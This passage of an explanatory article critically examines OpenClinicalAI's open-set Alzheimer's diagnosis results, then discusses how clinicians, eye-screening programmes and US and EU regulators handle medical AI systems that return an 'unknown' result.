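The network learns to recommend additions that earned a positive reward. Like the teacher that Meng and colleagues used, this calculation relies on hindsight.

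The formula doesn't include cost, so a questionnaire and a PET scan earn the same reward if they improve the probabilities equally. In the 2021 version, the size of the improvement doesn't matter either, so a PET scan that raises the probability of the correct diagnosis from 90.0% to 90.1% counts as a good next step, just like a memory test that raises it from 60% to 90%. Cost matters only in step 3, when the program looks for a cheap fallback test. The system avoids many expensive tests by stopping once it is confident, rather than by comparing their benefit with their price.

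All the training visits came from people with Alzheimer's or normal cognition, so the network never learned which examination would best show that a patient has neither.

### Detecting patients who fit neither class

OpenMax (Bendale and Boult, 2016) adds an "unknown" class to a classifier after training. It measures how far a new patient is from the typical patients in each known class, then compares this distance with the largest distances among correctly classified training patients.

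Let $v_j$ be the network's raw score for class $j$, and let $w_j$ be the estimated probability that the patient is too far away to belong to that class. In simplified form, OpenMax moves part of each score to "unknown":

$$\hat{v}_j = v_j(1 - w_j), \qquad \hat{v}_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_j v_j w_j$$

To turn the scores into probabilities, the program raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose a patient has a raw score of 4 for Alzheimer's and 1 for normal cognition. An ordinary classifier would assign Alzheimer's a 95% probability. But if the patient is unusual for both classes, with $w_j = 0.9$ for each, the scores become 0.4 for Alzheimer's, 0.1 for normal cognition and 4.5 for "unknown", which gets a probability of 97%.

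Standard OpenMax measures distance using the network's internal features. Huang and colleagues point out that these features mainly preserve what separates the known classes, so they may lose signs of other conditions. Their version instead uses 14 indicators from the interview and cognitive tests. For each class, the program checks whether each indicator is inside or outside the usual range, then compares the resulting pattern with patterns common in that class.

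One indicator is the CDR-SB, an 18-point rating of dementia severity. Its range is 2 to 18 for Alzheimer's and 0 for normal cognition. A score of 1 is outside both ranges, which counts as evidence for "unknown".

### Results in the open setting

The table shows the share of each group that received the right label and how many patients needed an MRI. FCN-MLP and DenseNet-XGBoost are conventional classifiers.

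| System | Alzheimer's | Normal | Unknown | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClinicalAI | 84.92% | 81.27% | 93.96% | 31% |
| OpenClinicalAI without OpenMax | 93.28% | 76.84% | 34.33% | 29% |
| DenseNet-XGBoost with a threshold | 54.83% | 33.33% | 88.88% | Everyone |
| FCN-MLP with a threshold | 91.93% | 90.00% | 14.64% | Everyone |
| FCN-MLP with the 14 indicators | 87.50% | 92.96% | 99.63% | Everyone |

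The last row comes from *OpenAPMax*, a companion paper on the indicators by Huang, Guan and colleagues (2023). They also tested standard OpenMax with a similar network, and it recognised only 28.63% of the unknown visits. The improvement therefore came from the 14 indicators, not from OpenMax itself.

With these indicators, FCN-MLP did better than OpenClinicalAI on all three groups. But FCN-MLP needs an MRI for every patient, and 744 of the test visits had none. OpenClinicalAI's main advantage in this comparison is that it works with fewer scans.

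The system needed even fewer MRIs in the closed setting, at only 71 of 716 visits. It separated Alzheimer's from normal cognition almost perfectly in that setting, with an area under the curve of 0.995.

### How good is an accuracy of 92.47%?

Huang and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 92.47% in the open setting. The sensitivities and group sizes give these counts:

| True group | Right label | Wrong label |
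|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 259 | 46 (unknown) |
| Normal cognition | 334 | 77 (unknown) |
| Impairment or memory concern | 4,357 | 280 (Alzheimer's or normal) |

OpenClinicalAI's correct labels add up to 4,950 of 5,353 visits, which matches the reported accuracy. But 4,637 of the visits belong to the "unknown" group, so a program that always answered "unknown" would be 86.6% accurate. A fairer measure is the average of the three sensitivities, which is 86.7% for OpenClinicalAI and 33.3% for that program.

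The system labelled 873 visits as either Alzheimer's or normal cognition. Of these labels, 593 were right and 280 (32%) were wrong. The system gave every label a probability of at least 95%. If those probabilities had been well calibrated for these patients, no more than about 5% of the labels would have been wrong.

The share of definite labels that are wrong depends heavily on the mix of patients. With the same sensitivities, it would be about 7% in a clinic where a quarter of patients had Alzheimer's, a quarter had normal cognition and half belonged in "unknown". A hospital would need to know its own mix before relying on either figure.

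Coverage was only 16%, so clinicians would still have to assess the patient in 84% of visits. Coverage was low mainly because "unknown" was the right answer for 87% of visits in the test set.

The 280 errors happen to equal the number of visits for memory concern. Huang and colleagues do not report results for the two unknown groups separately, so the system could have given a definite label to everyone with memory concern and still scored 93.96%.

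### Who had the expensive tests?

Patients who belonged in "unknown" had more of every expensive test:

| Examination | Alzheimer's or normal | Unknown group |
|---|---|---|
| MRI | 12.43% | 33.94% |
| PET for brain metabolism | 4.75% | 13.95% |
| PET for amyloid deposits | 5.87% | 8.67% |
| Genetic analysis | 1.96% | 9.38% |
| Spinal fluid | 0.28% | 5.13% |

Of the 240 spinal-fluid samples, 238 came from the unknown group. Huang and colleagues explain that the system makes extensive attempts to place a patient in a known class and returns "unknown" if they fail. This is expensive because the system keeps ordering tests while no label passes its threshold.

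*SCOPE-AD* (Yu, Koychev and colleagues, 2026), a later system built on ADNI, uses prices of $1,431 for an MRI, $2,975 for an amyloid PET scan and $574 for spinal fluid. At those prices, and if both kinds of PET cost the same, these tests would average about $500 per visit for patients with Alzheimer's or normal cognition and $1,190 for the unknown group. The extra results may still help the clinician who takes over the case, but the experiment did not measure that.

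### Did the test include hospitals without scanners?

Huang and colleagues had no data on hospitals' equipment, so if a visit had no PET result, they assumed that the hospital could not do a PET scan. But in a research study, the result may be missing because the schedule did not call for the scan or the patient declined it. The records also share the problem that tests were recorded selectively.

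They report that the system used 35 different sets of examinations and dealt with 40 "examination abilities" of hospitals. In 3,204 of the 5,353 visits, or 60%, it used only the interview and one category of cognitive information. The 40 abilities are not 40 hospitals. Each is a combination of tests that the system requested during a visit and the record did not contain. Adding up the visits in the 2021 supplement gives these totals:

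| Requested but missing | Visits | Share of all visits |
|---|---|---|
| Any examination | 1,694 | 32% |
| Blood and urine tests only | 1,010 | 19% |
| At least one kind of PET | 467 | 9% |
| MRI | 69 | 1% |

In the other 68% of visits, the system never requested a missing test, so those visits provide no evidence of how it copes without one. Blood and urine tests were missing most often, which is the reverse of the district hospital's problem. The evidence for a hospital with no MRI scanner comes from 69 visits.

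A better experiment would remove MRI and PET from every record, run the system again and compare the results. Huang and colleagues had the data to do this, since most of the visits included an MRI.

The loop can also return "unknown" either because the probability of "unknown" reached 0.8 or because the hospital had no further tests available. The main text does not separate these two groups, which matters because a patient in the second may need only a scan from another hospital.

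According to the supplement, the system stopped after the interview and cognitive information in 2,680 visits by patients in the unknown group. It cannot have run out of tests in these visits, because each of the 40 combinations includes at least one other simple test. At most 280 of the visits ended in a wrong definite label, so the probability threshold produced at least 2,400 (55%) of the 4,357 correct "unknown" results.

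The remaining 45% could have come from either route. If the tests ran out for a patient with mild impairment, the program automatically returned "unknown" and the benchmark counted it as correct, even if the network's output had favoured Alzheimer's.

### What did "unknown" mean in this test?

Mild cognitive impairment and memory concern are familiar to any memory clinic. Mild impairment also falls between the two known classes, so the system mostly had to detect intermediate scores rather than an unfamiliar disease.

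Some of those scores also helped define the correct diagnosis. *Surgery Is Not Associated With Early Presentation of Alzheimer's Disease*, another study that used ADNI, lists ADNI's diagnostic criteria. The overall Clinical Dementia Rating must be 0 for normal cognition, 0.5 for mild impairment, and 0.5 or 1 for Alzheimer's. The CDR-SB comes from the same assessment, so anyone who meets the criteria for mild impairment has a CDR-SB above 0, which is outside the system's range for normal cognition.

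A system can also partly reconstruct the memory concern label from scores on the Cognitive Change Index, a questionnaire about memory. According to *Tau levels are higher in objective subtle cognitive decline*, ADNI requires a score of at least 16 on the first 12 questions for this label. The system's range for normal cognition on these questions is 12 to 13.6. *Gender Differences in Elderly With Subjective Cognitive Decline* adds that people in the memory concern group perform normally on two standard memory and thinking tests, so it is mainly the questionnaire that separates them from the normal group.

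The results in *OpenAPMax* fit this explanation. With only the interview and cognitive tests, the model recognised 99.32% of unknown visits but 56.55% of Alzheimer's visits. Adding the other examinations raised recognition of Alzheimer's visits to 84.92% and lowered recognition of unknown visits to 93.96%. The scans helped confirm Alzheimer's, while the cognitive scores were enough to detect the unknown group.

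Yu and colleagues removed the cognitive variables that define the labels, and their system recognised only 63.91% of patients with mild impairment. This figure is not directly comparable with OpenClinicalAI's, because they trained their system to name mild impairment as a third diagnosis and used only each person's first visit. Still, the 30-point gap suggests that OpenClinicalAI's test was easier than diagnosis in a real clinic.

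A patient with a disease that ADNI does not cover could be much harder to detect, and the test included no such patients. If the woman at the district hospital has a rare inflammation of the brain, her cognitive scores may all fall within the ranges for Alzheimer's. She would then look like a typical Alzheimer's patient on the 14 indicators, and the system might give her that diagnosis with high confidence.

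### Limitations and later work

Huang and colleagues give two limitations. The system still needs to be tested in prospective clinical studies, which follow new patients, and any hospital using it would have to collect and process data to ADNI's standards. Meeting those standards would be difficult for the small hospitals in poorer areas that the team most wants to help.

ADNI's participants also differ from patients at such hospitals. About 92% of the people in the data were White, and 81% had at least 14 years of education. ADNI adjusts its own memory cut-off for education, but the ranges for the 14 indicators are the same for everyone.

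Huang and colleagues did not compare the system with clinicians. In 2021 they argued that a comparison was unnecessary because the system was almost perfect in the closed setting and passes atypical patients on. However, the system failed to pass on 280 visits that it should have, and neither argument accounts for them.

No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment or tried the system with new patients. Two related systems appeared in 2026, but neither can return "unknown".

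Yu and colleagues' system includes each test's price in its objective and removes unavailable tests before choosing. On 333 test patients it spent an average of $50.46, because it almost always ordered a $50 cognitive assessment and then stopped. Its macro-F1 was 77.7%. Having every available result raised that to 79.6% but cost $5,889, so a hospital without a PET scanner would lose very little by this measure.

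The full system scored 3.4 points higher than a version limited to cognitive tests, which scored 74.3%, yet it ordered only about two non-cognitive tests per 1,000 patients. Those few tests cannot account for the gain, so the versions must differ in some other way.

*ProMUSE* (Doan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) always uses the same order: clinical data, then MRI, then PET if the model is still uncertain. After PET, the system must give a diagnosis. Every visit in the data had all three kinds of information, so the experiment did not test how the system handles missing equipment.

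ProMUSE reduced PET use by at least 65%, but it was weak at telling mild impairment from Alzheimer's. On ADNI, it classified 72.3% of these cases correctly, a lower share than any of the 16 methods in the comparison. On another dataset, its accuracy at distinguishing normal cognition from mild impairment was 99%, but its area under the curve was 0.5, no better than chance. The accuracy was misleading because nearly everyone in that test had normal cognition, so a model could score high by always predicting normal cognition.

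Other patient records could test the "unknown" result more strictly. *Computerized decision support to optimally funnel patients through the diagnostic pathway* used data from two groups of memory-clinic patients, including 202 with frontotemporal dementia, vascular dementia or dementia with Lewy bodies. Its pathway adds tests in a fixed order, and only if the diagnosis is still uncertain. With cognitive tests, MRI and spinal fluid, it was 77% accurate at separating normal cognition, Alzheimer's and these three diseases. Researchers could train OpenClinicalAI on the Alzheimer's and normal cases alone, then count how many of the 202 patients it wrongly diagnosed with Alzheimer's.

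## What should happen to a patient after an unknown result?

An unknown result ends the model's part in a case, but the patient still has symptoms. If the screen shows only "unknown", the next clinician cannot tell whether to arrange a scan, wait, or look for a disease the model doesn't cover.

### What should the result contain?

Suppose the 76-year-old woman with memory trouble has had every useful test at the district hospital, which has no brain scanner of any kind. A usable result might look like this (the details are invented):

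| Entry | Result for the memory patient, 1 March |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Unknown |
| Cause | This hospital has no brain scanner. She resembles patients in the training data, but that check can miss rare diseases. |
| Evidence used | Interviews with her and her daughter, memory tests, normal thyroid and vitamin B12 results |
| Diagnoses still open | Alzheimer's disease 55%, vascular dementia 30%, other diseases on the list 15% in total |
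| Dangerous conditions not excluded | Bleeding around the brain, a brain tumour, inflammation of the brain |
| Examinations needed | MRI, or CT if she cannot have MRI, to look for the dangerous conditions. Amyloid PET if the result could change her treatment. The regional hospital has all three scanners. |
| Urgency | MRI or CT by 15 March. Emergency care for a seizure, weakness on one side, a severe new headache or sudden drowsiness. |
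| Responsible | Dr Mensah at the district hospital, until a named doctor at the regional hospital accepts her. Review on 15 March, whether or not she has had the scan. |

The clinician can tell from the cause whether a journey would help. The regional hospital can see from the list of evidence that it doesn't need to repeat her blood tests and that nobody has yet seen an image of her brain.

The probabilities cover only the diseases on the model's list, which may omit a dangerous condition such as brain inflammation, so dangerous conditions need a separate entry. A hospital could keep a fixed list of them for each complaint and remove a condition only when a test excludes it. Even unlikely conditions can belong on this list. If missing a curable bleed causes a loss of 1,000 and a scan that reliably detects it costs 5, the scan is worth doing whenever the probability of a bleed is above 0.5%.

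The PET scan would provide the most information about the leading diagnosis, but the MRI is more urgent. A model that ranks tests by how well they distinguish Alzheimer's from vascular dementia might omit the MRI from its result.

Most of these entries can come from the model's existing calculations and the hospital's list of available tests, but the last one requires a person to accept responsibility. OpenClinicalAI's unknown cases are meant to go to senior clinicians, but a small hospital may not have one. The doctor who received the unknown result should remain responsible for the patient until another doctor takes over.

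### Treating without a diagnosis

A doctor can treat an unconfirmed disease if its probability is above the treatment threshold. The threshold depends on the treatment as well as the disease. If withholding a treatment from someone who needs it causes a loss of 10, and giving it needlessly causes a loss of 2, the threshold is 2/12, or 17%. For a riskier drug with corresponding losses of 20 and 30, the threshold is 60%. If the probability of disease is 55%, the doctor should give the first treatment but not the second.

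For the woman with memory trouble, controlling high blood pressure makes sense whichever type of dementia she has. But antibody drugs that clear amyloid deposits from the brain can cause brain swelling and bleeding, and they have nothing to clear if there are no deposits, so doctors confirm the deposits before prescribing them.

Treatment can also make a later diagnosis harder. Antibiotics may stop bacteria from growing in a blood culture, so the doctor should take the blood sample before giving them, even if a laboratory elsewhere has to process it. Improvement after treatment does not confirm the diagnosis, because many illnesses improve on their own.

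### Watching and safety-netting

According to *Optimising GPs’ communication of advice to facilitate patients’ self-care and prompt follow-up*, a review of research on general practice, most consultations in primary care end without a definitive diagnosis. Doctors often wait to see whether symptoms develop or fade, an approach called the "test of time", but the review warns that waiting can harm patients unless the doctor also arranges a safety net.

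The expected harm from waiting is roughly the probability of a dangerous condition, times the loss from each week of delay, times the number of weeks. Suppose a patient has a 2% probability of a treatable brain inflammation, and each week of delay adds a loss of 10 if the patient has it. The expected loss is then 2.4 for waiting 12 weeks and 0.4 for waiting two. If a review visit costs 0.5 and an immediate transfer costs 2, the best choice is a review after two weeks, with a total of 0.9.

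That figure assumes that the patient comes back and that the review would reveal the inflammation. If a share $m$ of such patients miss the review and nobody notices until week 12, the total becomes

$$0.9 + 2m$$

and immediate transfer is better once $m$ exceeds 55%. A clinic that phones everyone who misses a review can therefore safely watch patients whom another clinic should send away at once. No review date makes watching safe if the condition could kill or disable the patient before then.

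Safety-netting means telling patients which changes need prompt care and how to get it. The term dates from 1987, when the GP Roger Neighbour proposed that doctors ask themselves what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will know if they are wrong, and what they would do then. *Patients’ and clinicians’ views on the appropriate use of safety-netting advice*, an interview study from Sweden, lists four things the patient needs to hear:

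- that the diagnosis is uncertain
- how the illness is likely to develop, and how quickly
- which symptoms to look out for
- when and how to seek further help

A model could draft this advice from the entries in the unknown result. But the woman with memory trouble may forget it, so her daughter needs a written copy. If she lived alone, safety-netting would protect her only weakly, and the doctor should shorten the wait.

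Safety netting is popular, but the evidence for it is thin. *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations*, a study of video-recorded UK consultations, notes that it is part of the Royal College of General Practitioners' curriculum and that GPs have been criticised for leaving it out. Yet *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process* says there are no widely accepted guidelines on how best to do it. The Swedish researchers add that few interventions against diagnostic error have been tested, and they know of none in systematic use.

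Doctors do not always tell patients when a diagnosis is uncertain, according to *How is diagnostic uncertainty communicated and managed in real world primary care*. They have to balance what patients expect, the harm from a missed disease, and the risk of sending too many people to specialists. Patients also differ in how they react to being told. An unknown result puts the uncertainty in the record, which makes it harder to avoid, but the doctor still has to explain it.

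Software can also help with follow-up. *Harnessing the Electronic Health Care Record to Optimize Patient Safety* proposes a way to evaluate electronic safety-netting tools, and suggests that good safety-netting may prevent delayed referrals and reduce unnecessary return visits. After an unknown result, the most useful function is probably a simple alert to the responsible doctor when the review date passes without a visit.

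### Transferring the patient

Even when a transfer is worth its cost, it is safe only if the patient can travel and the other hospital has agreed to receive them. That hospital must also be able to run the test that week. An unstable patient may need treatment before the journey or an escort during it.

A transfer can fail without anyone noticing. If the woman never arrives at the regional hospital, it won't open a case, and the district hospital may already have closed its own because it referred her. In the sample result, Dr Mensah therefore remains responsible for her until a named doctor accepts her, and the review date stays in place even if the scan is booked.

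### What happened in eye clinics?

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness, has the longest record of deployed AI systems that sometimes give no result. A clinic photographs the back of each eye, and the software reports whether the patient needs a specialist. It gives no result if the photographs are too poor to read.

In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI approved in the US. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* gives its sensitivity as 87.2% and its specificity as 90.7% in trials with 900 patients, but those figures exclude patients with no result. In the main trial, published by Abràmoff and colleagues in 2018, the software gave no usable result for 33 of the 852 patients who had a complete reference diagnosis, or about 4%.

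The rate was much higher in the Thai clinics that Beede and colleagues studied for a 2020 paper on a Google system. The software rejected about a fifth of the images, often because nurses had to take them in rooms they couldn't darken. Patients whose images were rejected faced a referral to a specialist elsewhere, on another day, even if their eyes were healthy. Some nurses were frustrated because they thought they could read the rejected images themselves.

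Both systems are now old, and newer studies report very different rates:

| Study setting | No usable result | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR trial, 2018 | about 4% | Patients |
| Thai clinics, 2020 | about 20% | Images |
| Routine screening, IDx-DR | 7.8% from missing images alone | Patients |
| Routine screening, RetCAD | 5.7% from missing images alone | Patients |
| Retisalud programme, EyeArt | 0.2% | Images |
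| Public clinic in India | 0.6% | Eyes |

The two figures for routine screening come from *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* and exclude IDx-DR's further rejections. The EyeArt figure, 4 of 1,996 images, comes from *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*.

Failure rates per photograph can't be compared directly with failure rates per patient. If each of four photographs has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, about 19% of patients will have at least one bad photograph. Studies also define failure differently. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* counted an image as ungradable if its two quality checkers disagreed about it. So these studies don't show whether software now declines to give a result less often than it did in 2018.

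A low rate of unreadable results isn't necessarily good either. In the Indian clinic described in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes unreadable, but the software graded all but four of those 50. Twenty-one of the 50 had a cataract, a clouding of the lens that needs an eye doctor's attention, and the software graded all 21. If it reports "no retinopathy" for such an eye, the patient may miss the eye examination that an unreadable result should lead to, and go home with an untreated cataract and a retina that nobody has properly seen.

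To see how much the follow-up matters, suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have disease that needs a specialist. The software has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%, and poor images are equally common in people with and without disease.

| Share with no result | Referrals after a positive result | Referrals for no result | Diseased patients the software misses | Diseased patients with no result |
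|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 161 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| 21% | 133 | 210 | 10 | 21 |

At the higher rate, the specialist sees about 340 people instead of 200. If nobody follows up the patients with no result, twice as many cases go undetected among them as through the software's own mistakes.

There is little research on whether these patients reach a specialist. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a systematic review, found that AI screening makes patients more likely to attend a referral. But the studies it covers lack data on ungradable images, and it cites an earlier review in which nearly 31 studies excluded such images from their results. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a recent study in Liberia, also reports accuracy among gradable cases. A screening programme should count everyone it tried to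 photograph and report how many eventually got a diagnosis.

### How do clinicians respond when a model defers?

Simulations of referral usually assume that a clinician who receives a deferred case will decide as if there were no model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 US hospital clinicians. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can be caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination. Each cause has its own treatment.

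Every clinician first treated three patients without AI. They then treated six more with a model that scored each of the three causes. Half the group, chosen at random, saw all the scores. For the others, the researchers hid every wrong score, along with a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The results below cover the decisions for which the model's score was wrong or hidden, and the same kind of decisions without AI:

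| What the clinician saw | Right decisions | Needless treatment | Missed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| All scores, including wrong ones | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the model defers | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Needless treatment is the share of absent conditions that clinicians treated, and missed treatment is the share of present conditions that they did not treat. Hiding the wrong scores brought needless treatment back to its original level, but missed treatment stayed as high as when clinicians saw those scores. The rise in missed treatment was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not.

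Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may read a deferral as a sign that the condition is absent, although everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool, compared with 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. Tiredness may also explain part of the increase, because the cases without AI always came first.

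The experiment is a good reason to name the conditions that have not been ruled out. "Heart failure not excluded" is harder to mistake for "no heart failure" than a message that the model defers. Nobody seems to have tested whether this wording reduces missed treatment, though a small change to the same experiment would be enough to test it.

Listing probabilities carries a risk, because if the woman's doctor reads "Alzheimer's disease 55%" first, the doctor may stop looking for anything else. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), which used wildlife-conservation data, Bondi and colleagues found that people judged more accurately when they knew that the model had deferred but did not see its prediction. One compromise is to show the dangerous conditions and missing tests first, and reveal the probabilities after the doctor has recorded an initial opinion. In an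 emergency, the doctor should see everything immediately.

Deferrals also take reviewers' time. At ten minutes per case, reviewing the 277 cases that Decision2Care deferred would take about 46 hours, or 41 minutes for each of the 67 errors among them. Each review would take less time with a good summary and more with a bare "unknown", because the reviewer would then have to reconstruct the case from the record. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study also rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they worked without AI (1.17).

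### Who gets "unknown" most often?

Raising a model's confidence threshold usually makes its remaining answers more accurate on average, but it can make them worse for some groups. Jones and colleagues demonstrated this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). It happens when the model is confident about its errors in one group and hesitant about its correct answers. A hypothetical clinic with 900 patients in group A and 100 in group B shows how:

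| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the threshold | 810 of 900 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 87% |
| Right among answers kept | 700 of 710 (99%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 95% |
| Patients with "unknown" | 21% | 50% | 24% |

Patients in group B are now more than twice as likely to get no diagnosis, and the diagnoses they do get are usually wrong, even though the threshold seems to have worked overall. Jones and colleagues found that abstaining can work well when a model is equally accurate for every group before it abstains. They left the fairness of unequal coverage to later work.

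Some inequality comes from a system's design. IDx-DR needs two images of each eye, so it may not be able to analyse a patient with only one eye, whereas RetCAD can work from a single eye. Cataracts become more common with age, so software that correctly rejects cloudy images will return "unknown" more often for older people. That is the right output as long as these patients then get the eye examination.

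Hospitals with little equipment will also get more unknown results, because their patients' records contain less evidence. Suppose a model diagnoses 90% of patients at a well-equipped hospital and 50% at a poorly equipped district hospital. The rest are referred elsewhere, but 40% of them never make the journey. Out of every 1,000 patients, 40 at the first hospital and 200 at the second end up without a diagnosis. Lowering the confidence threshold at the district hospital would make coverage more equal but give its patients more wrong diagnoses. Paying for transport would help more referred patients make the journey, and installing the missing test would reduce the number who need to.

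A hospital can look for these problems by counting how many patients in each group get "unknown", how many of the model's answers for that group are wrong, and how many of the patients with "unknown" have a diagnosis three months later. The last figure is the hardest to collect because the diagnosis is often in another hospital's records.

### What do regulators require?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its current position is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from 6 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by a regulatory consultancy, gives the four criteria that software must meet to stay outside device regulation:

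1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms and laboratory results.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations about it.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so need not rely mainly on the software.

A program that reads PET images is therefore a device, while one that uses the radiologist's written report may not be. Software that lists possible diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory values for a doctor to review can also meet the criteria. Software that gives one specific diagnosis generally fails the third criterion, although the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. By this standard, an unknown result with several open diagnoses is easier to justify than a single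 confident answer. A model that ordered tests without a doctor's approval would probably not meet the criteria, since the guidance covers software that does not replace or direct professional judgement.

The fourth criterion also covers disclosure. Software should disclose its known limitations and point out missing or unusual inputs, according to a summary by the training organisation CITI Program. For the memory patient, that would include the absence of any brain scan. Software for time-critical decisions generally fails this criterion, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) also describes urgency as a factor against meeting it. A model for emergency patients is therefore likely to be regulated as a device.

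The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that these include most diagnostic software, because EU device law already requires an outside body to assess it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Device law still applies in the meantime.

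The European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's text on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The system's design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Jabbour and colleagues' results point to a different mistake, reading too much into a system giving no answer. The duty to make output interpretable could also cover that mistake.

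The European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it, such as a missing scanner. When appropriate, the instructions must also give its performance for specific groups of patients. The article does not explicitly require developers to report how often each group gets no answer, so a developer could report accuracy for every group and omit this figure, which matters most to group B.

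These duties may change before they take effect. In December 2025, the Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, with only limited application of the AI Act. The European Parliament's public health committee has kept most of the wider proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Neither the FDA's four criteria nor the two EU articles make a particular doctor responsible for a patient after an unknown result, so each hospital has to assign that responsibility itself.
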